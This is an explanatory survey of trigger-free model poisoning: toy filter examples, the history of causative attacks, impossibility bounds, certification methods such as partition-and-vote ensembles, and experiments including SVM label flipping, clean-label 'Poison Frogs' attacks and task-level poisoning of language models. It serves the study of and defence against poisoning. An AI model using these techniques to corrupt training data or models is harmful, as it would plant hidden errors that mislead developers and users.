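# Decision rule poisoning: tampering that makes a model misbehave on clean inputs

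## What decision rule poisoning is

Decision rule poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data, training process or parameters so that the model gives wrong or biased outputs on ordinary inputs. The tampering corrupts the rule the model uses to turn inputs into outputs, so nobody has to alter the inputs or add a secret signal to them. For example, a spam filter trained on doctored mail may let through a spam message that nobody has altered to evade it.

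"Decision rule poisoning" is more a description than an established term. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, has no glossary entry for it. The taxonomy uses the terms "availability poisoning" and "targeted poisoning", and older papers use "causative attacks". "Trigger-free poisoning" would mean much the same thing.

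### How a model learns a rule

Most of the basic definitions come from supervised learning, in which a training program works through examples that already carry an answer: emails with the label "spam" or "legitimate", say, or records of network traffic with the label "normal" or "intrusion". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard formal statement. There is a training set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input and its label; a family $F$ of candidate rules; and a loss function $\ell$, which scores how far a rule's answer lies from the label. Training picks the rule with the smallest total loss:

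$$f^* = \mathrm{argmin}_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The result, $f^*$, is the model's decision rule, the mapping from inputs to outputs that it has learned. The computer stores a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that specify one rule from the family. If the model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the rule also determines a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output changes from one class to another.

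The formula is vulnerable because it sums over every example in the training set and counts a false example as much as a true one. Training also assumes stationarity, meaning that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the training examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker who controls some of the training data can easily break this assumption.

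### A filter with two parameters

For example, suppose a very small filter classifies items by a single score for how suspicious each one looks. The training set holds nine legitimate items with scores from 1 to 3 in steps of a quarter, which average 2, and nine malicious items with scores from 7 to 9, which average 8. The filter stores these two averages as its parameters and assigns each new item to the class with the nearer average. Its decision boundary is 5, halfway between them, so it blocks an item that scores 5.5.

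Now an attacker adds one more item to the training set, with a score of 22 and the false label "legitimate". The ten "legitimate" scores add up to 18 + 22 = 40, so their average is 4. The halfway point moves to 6. The malicious item at 5.5 now passes, although nobody has changed it.

All eighteen honest items still land on the correct side of the new boundary, so the filter's accuracy on them is 100% both before and after the attack. The only training example the filter gets wrong is the false one, because 22 is far over on the malicious side.

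The attacker controlled one training example in nineteen. Researchers call this number or share the poison budget. With ninety legitimate items instead of nine, the same false item would have moved the boundary by only about 0.11. The effect also depends on how the filter summarises its data. If it stored the median of each class (the middle value) instead of the mean, the false item would have shifted the legitimate value from 2 to 2.125 and the boundary from 5 to about 5.06, and the filter would still block the item at 5.5. An extreme value affects the median only by adding one more value on its side, no matter how far out it lies. Enough false items can still corrupt the median, however. Eight could push the legitimate median no higher than 3, the largest honest score, but a ninth would let the attacker move it as far as they liked. Mathematicians have derived similar limits on tolerable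 corruption for much more general settings.

### Evasion, backdoors and a border case

Evasion achieves a similar result by changing the input at the time of use and leaving the model alone. Against the toy filter, a spammer would reword the message until its score fell from 5.5 to 4.9. In decision rule poisoning, the message still scores 5.5, but the attacker has moved the boundary above that score. A "clean" input here may be malicious, but no attacker has altered it to exploit the model.

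A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first such attack to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2017. Gu's group put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified any image that had the patch. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive models that need control of both.

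Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to cause errors in general, and targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. The survey defines both by the mistakes a model makes on clean test samples, and backdoors by the mistakes it makes on samples that contain the trigger.

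| Attack | What the attacker alters beforehand | What the attacker alters at the time of use | Accuracy on clean test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Nothing | The input | Unchanged |
| Backdoor | Training data, training process or parameters | The input, by adding the trigger | Close to normal |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training data, training process or parameters | Nothing | Falls |
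| Targeted poisoning | Training data, training process or parameters | Nothing | Close to normal |

Some sources classify the attacks differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoor poisoning as a specialised subset of targeted poisoning because it too affects only specific inputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes all "integrity" poisoning in terms of backdoors and hidden triggers, so the trigger-free kind has no obvious place in its classification.

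A language model that slants its answer whenever the conversation turns to a certain company, or adds an advertisement whenever someone asks for a summary, is a borderline case. The topic or request is a trigger in a loose sense, but the user supplies it in the ordinary course of asking, and the attacker doesn't have to touch the input. It seems most useful to classify such cases by who has to put the activating feature into the input. If ordinary users do so unprompted, the input is clean and the case counts as decision rule poisoning. This includes task-level poisoning, which makes a language model insert chosen content whenever it performs one kind of task.

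The closest formal term for this is "identity trigger", from *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). Most attacks in that review have a trigger function that modifies the data, but an identity trigger leaves the data as it is. The attacker instead changes training labels or the training procedure, and expects the model to misbehave on the chosen data points without altering them. Asking who supplies the feature does not settle every case. Vassilev and colleagues mention face-recognition attacks in which the triggers were physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. This is a backdoor because the attacker puts on the sunglasses deliberately, but a stranger wearing the same pair might set it off without the attacker's involvement.

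### Three routes to the rule

An attacker can get at a decision rule through the training data, through the training process, or through the stored parameters.

Data poisoning, the adding, changing or removing of training examples, requires the least access. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* explains that an outsider usually cannot get into an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one, because web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks) collect malware samples for training. Cinà and colleagues add that many organisations cannot afford to gather and label their own data, so they take it from sources they cannot vet. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, adds a second risk because the starting model is usually downloaded too.

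In the toy filter the attacker chose both the score and the label, but attackers don't always control both. In "clean-label" poisoning, someone else assigns the label and the attacker controls only the example itself. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic setting, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or another external method determine its label. Systems that keep learning while in use change their rules over time by design. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that this gives an adversary a chance to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

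To tamper with the training process, an attacker needs access to it. A company that lacks computing power may outsource all of its training. Cinà and colleagues describe how an untrustworthy firm would then control every part of the resulting model, though the customer could still measure the model's accuracy on held-back data. An attacker can also tamper with training through code. Vassilev and colleagues describe the Dropout Attack, which manipulates the random numbers used in training and can lower a model's accuracy on chosen classes without any false examples. They also discuss federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a dishonest participant can send a malicious update.

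Parameter tampering changes a model without using the training process. Someone with write access to the toy filter could replace the stored 2 with a 4 and get the same boundary at 6, and inspecting the training data would reveal nothing wrong. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify this as a "model attack" rather than poisoning because it typically targets a trained model. Sources also differ on the term "model poisoning". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* uses it for a corrupted training procedure, while Vassilev and colleagues use it for direct control of the model and its parameters.

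### From indiscriminate to targeted

Attackers also differ in how many inputs they want to affect. Barreno and colleagues treat this as a spectrum in both of their papers. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker wants errors across a broad class of inputs, perhaps so many that the owner switches the system off. At the targeted end, the attacker may need an error on only one input. Subpopulation poisoning lies in between: the attacker wants errors on one natural group of inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as sharing certain features or clustering together in the model's internal representation.

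The 2010 paper gives a small example of a targeted attack on a spam filter that looks only at which words a message contains. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Beforehand, the spammer sends a harmless message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The words are the same, so the filter cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it may later let the sales pitch through without the spammer having to change a word. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless message before the campaign starts, and words that strongly indicate spam are harder to make look legitimate.

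Such an attack can leave overall test accuracy almost unchanged, mostly because accuracy is an average over test inputs. If the poisoning flips one correct answer in a test set of 10,000 inputs, accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the target is not in the test set, accuracy may not change at all. If the target is a group that makes up 1% of the test set, accuracy falls by at most one point, even if the model gets every member wrong. Indiscriminate poisoning isn't hidden by this averaging, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it usually detectable from standard performance figures.

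Arithmetic alone would not be enough if every change to the rule also affected other inputs. This happens in the toy filter, where the boundary is a single point and moving it from 5 to 6 lets through everything in between. Large neural networks are far more flexible. Zhao and colleagues note that they can memorise outliers or poisoned samples without getting noticeably worse on benign ones, so the boundary can in effect change around one target and stay the same elsewhere. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines a targeted attack as one that forces specific outputs on selected inputs and leaves other predictions unaffected. Experimenters therefore report both ordinary accuracy and an attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted.

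### From 2006 to the NIST taxonomy

The idea grew out of computer security. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked what would happen if an adversary deliberately "mis-trained" an intrusion detector, a program that learns to tell hostile network traffic from normal traffic. They called an attack "causative" if it alters training by influencing the training data, and "exploratory" if it only probes or exploits a finished system. They also classified attacks by how specific the target is and by the kind of security failure that results.

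Accounts differ on who introduced poisoning attacks. Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno's group, while Vassilev and colleagues name an attack of the same year on Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. The accounts are largely compatible, because Barreno's group supplied the general framework and the Polygraph work attacked a particular system. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

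The categories have changed since the 2010 version, so old and new papers may classify the same attack differently. In the 2010 version, integrity attacks let hostile inputs in and availability attacks keep legitimate ones out, and either can be targeted or indiscriminate. A merchant who mis-trains a filter to block a competitor's web traffic would be carrying out a targeted availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues combine the two distinctions, so that availability poisoning degrades a model on all samples, while targeted poisoning violates integrity on a few. Under their definitions, the merchant's attack would count as an integrity violation.

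NIST's involvement began with a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which a new draft series replaced in 2023. The finished edition of March 2025 sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Decision rule poisoning spans several of its categories, including availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and the forms of model poisoning that need no trigger. It excludes backdoor poisoning and evasion. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a further edition, focused on agentic systems (models that can take actions on their own), and invited comments until 18 December.

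## Mathematical limits and guarantees

Impossibility theorems show that no training method is guaranteed to withstand poisoning once a certain share of the data is corrupted. A certificate proves that a particular prediction would stay the same if up to a certain number of training examples were corrupted. For most models of practical interest that number is very small, so neither kind of proof applies to a wide range of amounts of corruption.

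### The malicious-noise bound

The classic impossibility theorem comes from Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who published it in 1993. In their setting, training examples arrive one at a time, and each time there is a fixed probability $\eta$ that an adversary may replace the honest example with any input and any label. The learner, meaning the training method, has to find a rule whose error rate on honest data is below a target $\varepsilon$. It has to succeed with high probability, whatever distribution the data follow. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this if

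$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a target error of 10%, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Extra data or computing power makes no difference.

In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) proves the theorem with two possible inputs. Suppose 90% of honest examples show a common input and 10% show a rare one. Two candidate rules agree about the common input and disagree about the rare one. At every chance, the adversary submits the rare input with the wrong label. At the threshold, the adversary supplies one example in eleven. So out of every eleven examples, on average, nine show the common input, one shows the rare input with the correct label, and one shows it with the wrong label.

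The learner therefore receives the rare input with both labels equally often. It would receive the same mixture if the other rule were true, so it cannot tell from the data which rule is correct. Whichever label it chooses for the rare input is wrong under one of the two rules, and that mistake results in 10% error, which misses the target. An adversary who controls more than one example in eleven can produce the same tie by submitting honest examples for the rest of its share.

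The proof also suggests why an adversary needs few false examples to attack rare inputs. The adversary only has to match the number of honest examples of that type. If a type of input makes up one in ten thousand honest examples, and no other example helps determine its label, about one false example in ten thousand is enough. A learner may do better on data where similar examples help determine each other's labels, because the theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every distribution, including the unfavorable one in the proof.

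Accidental errors are much easier to tolerate. If chance alone flips labels at a rate $\eta$, a rule with true error $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of $\eta + (1-2\eta)R$. For any $\eta$ below one half, the best rule still has the lowest measured error, but the learner needs more data to find it. A flip rate of 40% multiplies the number of examples needed by 25 in the bound that Diochnos gives. The statistical task gets no harder if chance selects the labels and an adversary decides whether to flip each one. But poisoners choose which examples to corrupt, and Diochnos gives a simple case in which a fairly modest budget of chosen changes leads to a catastrophically bad rule. Results about random label noise therefore don't guarantee protection against deliberate poisoning.

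### Robustness of a single prediction

Kearns and Li's theorem concerns average error, but a loan applicant cares about one decision. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, define robustness for a single input. Let $L$ be the training method, $T$ the training set and $L(T)$ the model that results. Let $\Delta(T)$ be the collection of all training sets within the attacker's budget. The prediction for an input $x$ is robust if

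$$\forall\, T' \in \Delta(T): \quad L(T')(x) = L(T)(x).$$

In words, every training set within the budget leads to the same answer for $x$.

The contents of $\Delta(T)$ depend on what the attacker could have done. If an owner suspects that an attacker added up to ten examples to the data, $\Delta(T)$ contains the present set and every set that remains after removing up to ten examples from it. The clean set must be among them, so a proof of robustness means that any such attack had no effect on this answer, even if the owner doesn't know which examples were planted.

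A robust answer can still be wrong, because the definition only requires models to agree with one another. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any poisoning within the budget.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* calls a method for proving robustness sound if every guarantee it issues is valid, and complete if it also finds every valid guarantee. If a sound but incomplete method fails to prove that a model is robust, the model may still be robust.

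### Antidote: reasoning about many training sets at once

The obvious way to check the definition is to retrain on every set in $\Delta(T)$, but the number of sets grows quickly. Drews and colleagues give an example with 13 numbers, each labelled white or black, up to two of which an attacker may have contributed. There are 78 ways to remove two numbers, 13 ways to remove one and one way to remove none, so a checker would have to train 92 models. With 1,000 examples, up to ten from the attacker, the number of models is about $10^{23}$.

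Their tool, Antidote, avoids this for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no tests. In the 13-number example, the tree has one test, which checks whether the number is 10 or less. Nine of the training numbers pass, and seven of those are white, so the tree classifies an input of 5 as white. Antidote works out what could change if any two training numbers were removed. The test at 10 would still be a best choice. Among the numbers that pass it, the white share would be lowest if two white ones were removed (5 out of 7, or 71%) and highest if two black ones were removed (100%). White stays in the majority across the whole range, so one calculation with ranges shows that the answer for 5 is robust, without 92 rounds of training.

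For bigger trees, Antidote repeats this at each test. It keeps every test that could be the best under some choice of removals, and it follows only the path that the input takes, so it doesn't have to represent whole trees.

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. For one image of a seven, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that the answer would remain "seven" even if up to 192 of the training images (about 1.5%) were poisoned. Checking this by retraining would have required roughly $10^{432}$ models.

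That image is a favourable case. With trees two tests deep, Antidote proved robustness to 64 poisoned elements for 38 of 100 test images, averaging about 800 seconds each. Running time rises steeply with depth. On a simplified black-and-white version of the images, the more precise of the tool's two modes averaged 0.3 seconds for trees one test deep and 933 seconds for trees four deep. Antidote is sound but incomplete because its ranges include combinations that no real training set would produce, so the remaining 62 images may or may not be vulnerable.

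### The fewest label changes that could flip an answer

One can ask for the smallest poisoning budget that changes an answer, instead of whether the answer survives a fixed budget. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The attacker can change training labels but not inputs, and knows only that the victim will use a linear model. The paper defines robustness as the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target input the class the attacker wants.

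Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number falls below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their tool, RobustRange, instead computes lower and upper bounds on the number. For the lower bound, it divides the training data into small groups, solves the problem exactly for each group and adds up the results. For the upper bound, it finds one linear classifier that gives the target the unwanted answer, then counts the training labels that differ from that classifier's predictions.

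Across 15 data sets, the reported average robustness can be as low as 3% of the training points. In the Census Income data, for example, the upper bound on robustness averages 2,542 labels out of 80,136. The average is proportionally lower in a set of 1,404 handwritten digits, at about 11 labels, and for one image of a zero, two label changes are enough to allow the answer "four".

These figures are upper bounds, so the true minimum may be smaller. The lower bounds seldom help, because they average less than one label on 11 of the 15 data sets. However, the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, and ordinary training may not select it. Gupta and colleagues tested this by changing the labels and retraining. On the five data sets with average upper bounds of about 4% or less, the retrained model assigned the target to the attacker's class in only 17% to 55% of cases. On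 eight of the other ten, which had higher bounds, it did so more than 90% of the time. The lowest figures therefore overstate how easily an attacker would succeed in practice.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Antidote and RobustRange analyse existing kinds of model and depend on those models being simple. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead changes the training method, which makes a guarantee easy to prove even for neural networks.

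The method first divides the training data into parts using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. An example's part depends only on that example, so adding or removing one example never moves another. If the method assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, a single insertion could move every later example to a different part.

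Levine and Feizi then train a separate model on each part. They sort the examples and fix the random seed so that the same part always produces the same model. To classify a new input, they run all the models and take the most common answer. If two classes tie, they choose the one with the lower number.

Inserting or deleting an example affects one part, one model and at most one vote. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of that vote. Voting therefore limits the effect of a damaged part, much as storing medians limited the effect of an extreme score in the toy filter.

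Suppose 100 models classify an image of a digit, with 70 votes for the winner, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other digits. The winner leads by 50. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so 25 insertions or deletions can at most produce a tie at 45 votes each. If ties favour the winner, the certificate covers 25. If they favour the runner-up, the 25th change could flip the answer, and the certificate covers 24. With classes in numerical order, a "one" that beats "seven" gets 25, while a "seven" that beats "one" gets 24. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the certified number is

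$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ gives a rival one extra vote if it would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. In both cases above the certificate therefore covers 12 altered examples.

The certified number can never exceed half the number of models, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. But more parts mean fewer examples for each model, and the models get worse. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs:

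| Data set | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions certified for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

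Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 images, and a majority vote of 3,000 poor models is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 weakened the models so much that both accuracy and the certificate fell.

Training many models takes less computation than one might expect, because each one uses only a small part of the data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in all on one graphics processor (1.5 minutes each), and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours. A user can also train them in parallel. The extra computation continues after training, because every prediction requires running every model.

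The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified at least half the test images against 392 label changes.

There may be little room for a fundamentally better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. Splitting the data into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each comes within a constant factor of that limit if the base models learn as efficiently as possible. This fits the table, where the certificates are large for digits and tiny for photographs. But it remains a conjecture,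 and a constant factor can matter a lot when the certified number is only 9.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make the voting proof less pessimistic. The proof assumes that each bad example can change a whole model's vote, but a model trained on thousands of examples will often make the same prediction despite a few false labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label changes it takes to turn each model towards each class, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 10 parts certified a median of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. The gap was wider on MNIST, with 356 changes for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200.

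Their calculation also works without partitioning the training data. A single model on CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's version certified no image beyond 500. These results cast doubt on the need for heavy partitioning, at least against label changes. But they hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks, where training reduces to a simpler mathematical problem. For a real network, the guarantee is an approximation that improves as the network gets wider. The CIFAR-10 network also had only one hidden layer, on top of features from a separate, pretrained model.

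For ordinary training, the effect of the worst possible poisoning attack can be computed exactly only at a very small scale. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* encodes the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it fully gives both the worst attack and a matching guarantee, so the method is sound and complete. The experiments used single-layer linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. In a test with 100 examples, where the attack changed labels, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when five or fewer changes were allowed. With more changes, it still produced valid guarantees, but not exact ones.

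Randomised training can also provide guarantees. Differential privacy, developed to protect personal data, adds noise during training so that no single example can shift the distribution of possible models very far. This also limits what a poisoner can achieve. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines noise in training with noise added to the input to obtain certificates that cover changes to both the training data and the input. Its experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

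*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition-and-vote training to language models with one to four billion parameters. These are small for current language models but much larger than the other certified models described here. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for one token is useless if the attacker can change an earlier one. In the paper's strictest method, all the models vote on each token before any of them moves on to the next.

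Certification can cover two properties of a model's output. An output is *stable* if no poisoning within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is *valid* if no poisoning within the budget can produce an output from a list of harmful ones. For example, if poisoning can change the first word of advice on cleaning a worktop from "You" to "To", the output is not stable, but it can still be valid if no poisoning within the budget can make it tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia or produce any other output on the list.

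Their strongest result concerns tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different valid tool call. The maximum for 500 models is 250, so the vote in such cases was nearly unanimous. The models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay but would require much more hardware.

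Longer text is harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference judgments into 20 parts and trained three models on them. With the best voting rule, the stability certificate covered about eight tokens against one corrupted example and about one token against nine. Voting also helped where no certificate applied. When they poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published backdoor attack that plants mentions of a chosen name, the attack's highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% with voting.

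### Outside the guarantee

A certificate guarantees a prediction only up to a stated number of changes to the training set. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Levine and Feizi's median is 9 insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set, and a tenth might or might not change the prediction. Their figures also assume that the attacker can choose a separate full set of changes for each test image, so causing many errors with one poisoned data set is harder than their figures imply.

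The budget also applies only to the data that the method splits. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees cover data for fine-tuning or preference training, but not the downloaded base model. If an attacker has already poisoned that model, all 500 copies start with the same flaw, and a majority vote cannot correct a flaw that most copies share. The label-only methods depend on shared image features in a similar way.

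The proofs also don't cover tampering with the training process or the finished model. They treat training as a fixed calculation on the data, and the mixed-integer method also assumes a particular random seed and order of examples. An attacker can violate these assumptions by altering the training code or the stored parameters, without changing any examples. A vote might still withstand some of this tampering, since 24 corrupted models out of 100 could not overturn a lead of 70 to 20, however they were corrupted. But an attacker who can rewrite stored models can probably also rewrite the program that counts the votes.

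The definition of robustness also fits some kinds of behaviour better than others. "The same answer" has a clear meaning when the answer is a class label. For a paragraph of text, stability is stricter than most users need, and validity requires somebody to list the harmful outputs in advance. Such a list is hard to write for task-level poisoning, because a model that inserts a recommendation for one product into every summary can word it differently each time.

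## Experiments on classifiers

A certificate puts an upper bound on the damage any attacker can do within a budget. Researchers can find a lower bound on the worst-case damage by building an attack, training a model on the poisoned data and counting the errors. If the attack fails, a better one may still exist. Most of the well-known experiments on classifiers date from 2011 to 2021, and recent work has mainly shown how much their averages leave out.

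### The attacker's problem and the victim's

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker selects some false examples. The victim, who doesn't know about them, picks the rule with the smallest total loss on the combined data. The attacker then measures the damage on clean data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, give an indiscriminate version, which in simplified form is

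$$\max_{|P| \le \epsilon |S|} \mathrm{Risk}(f_P), \quad \text{where} \quad f_P = \mathrm{argmin}_{f \in F} \sum_{(x,y) \in S \cup P} \ell(f(x), y).$$

Here $S$ is the clean training set, $P$ is the set of false examples, $\epsilon$ is the poison budget as a share of the clean set, and Risk is the share of clean inputs that the trained model gets wrong. The second half of the formula describes ordinary training. In the toy filter, the damage was the malicious item that got through.

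Other goals need a different measure of damage. For a targeted attack, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Risk with a measure of how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer on one chosen input. For subpopulation poisoning, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measures the added error both inside and outside the group. The attacker wants the added error inside the group to be large and the added error outside it, called collateral damage, to be small.

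In every version, the attacker can influence the rule only through training. They can make the model learn a disastrous rule only if that rule best fits a data set in which nearly all the examples are clean.

### One false example among a hundred

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published an early demonstration in 2012, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The researchers trained linear SVMs to tell handwritten 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s, and 4s from 0s. Each training set had 100 images, and the test sets had about 2,000 images of each digit.

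The researchers then added a single image with a false label. In the runs the paper illustrates, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. An image designed to increase errors did much more harm than an ordinary image with a flipped label.

The geometry is similar to the toy filter's. A training example well on the correct side of an SVM's margin adds no penalty and has no influence on the boundary. An example on the wrong side adds a penalty that grows with its distance. One false example deep in the other class's territory therefore adds a large penalty, and training tilts the boundary to reduce it, even if some genuine images end up on the wrong side. With a linear SVM, the possible damage keeps growing as the false example moves further out, so the researchers had to limit how far it could go. The small training set also made the boundary easy to tilt, because 100 images do little to fix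 its position in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

The attacker in this experiment knew the whole training set, an assumption the paper calls generally unrealistic, and controlled the label of the added image. Results varied a lot between small samples. Suya and colleagues later criticised evaluations on such heavily reduced data. When they tested linear SVMs on the digits 1 and 7 with a poisoning budget of 3%, the best of four more recent attacks raised the error by less than 4 percentage points. The 2012 result shows that one example can greatly affect a model trained on a small dataset, but it is a poor guide to what happens with larger ones.

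### Chosen errors and random errors

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had studied false labels a year earlier. Their 2011 paper, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, reportedly found that flipping about 40% of the training labels at random was enough to degrade an SVM. This suggests that SVMs tolerate random labeling errors well, but smaller percentages can also do harm. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites work by Zhang and Yang in which linear SVMs got significantly worse with only 5% of labels flipped. The tolerable amount depends on the data, which labels are wrong, and how much lost accuracy counts as degradation.

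Comparing attacks that flip the same number of labels is more informative. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) flipped labels in several ways and measured the error. In one test with 20% of the labels flipped, four methods of choosing which labels to flip raised the error to nearly 50%, no better than a coin toss. Random flips barely reached 30%.

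Random errors fall on both sides of the boundary and pull it in opposing directions, so much of their effect cancels. This is the geometric counterpart of the result on random label noise that Diochnos describes. Errors chosen by an attacker can all pull the boundary the same way, and can give influence to examples that would otherwise have had none. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, explain that the 2011 attack concentrated on examples the SVM would normally ignore, because a false label is likely to make the boundary depend on them.

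Xiao and colleagues concluded, however, that flipping the labels of training examples far from the decision boundary may have little effect on non-linear SVMs, which can have curved boundaries. A curved boundary can presumably bend around an isolated mislabeled example without changing the answers around it, whereas a straight boundary has to tilt as a whole.

### Poison with correct labels

Both SVM experiments depended on false labels, which a careful reviewer might catch. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues tested whether correctly labeled images could change a neural network's classification of one chosen photograph. They assumed the attacker knew the network and its parameters but not the training data.

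The first experiment used a large network that was already trained on other images. All of its layers except the last were frozen, and the last was retrained to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The experiment was run 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target and one poison image added to the training set. The attack succeeded every time. Overall accuracy, which was 99.5% before poisoning, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 0.4.

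The frozen layers convert each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer draws a flat boundary through the space of features. Suppose the target is a fish. The poison image looks like a dog to a person, who labels it "dog", but its features nearly match those of the fish. Training has to rotate the boundary to put the poison on the dog side, which puts the nearby target there too. The boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. Accuracy barely changed, probably because a boundary in 2,048 dimensions can rotate that far without crossing many clean images.

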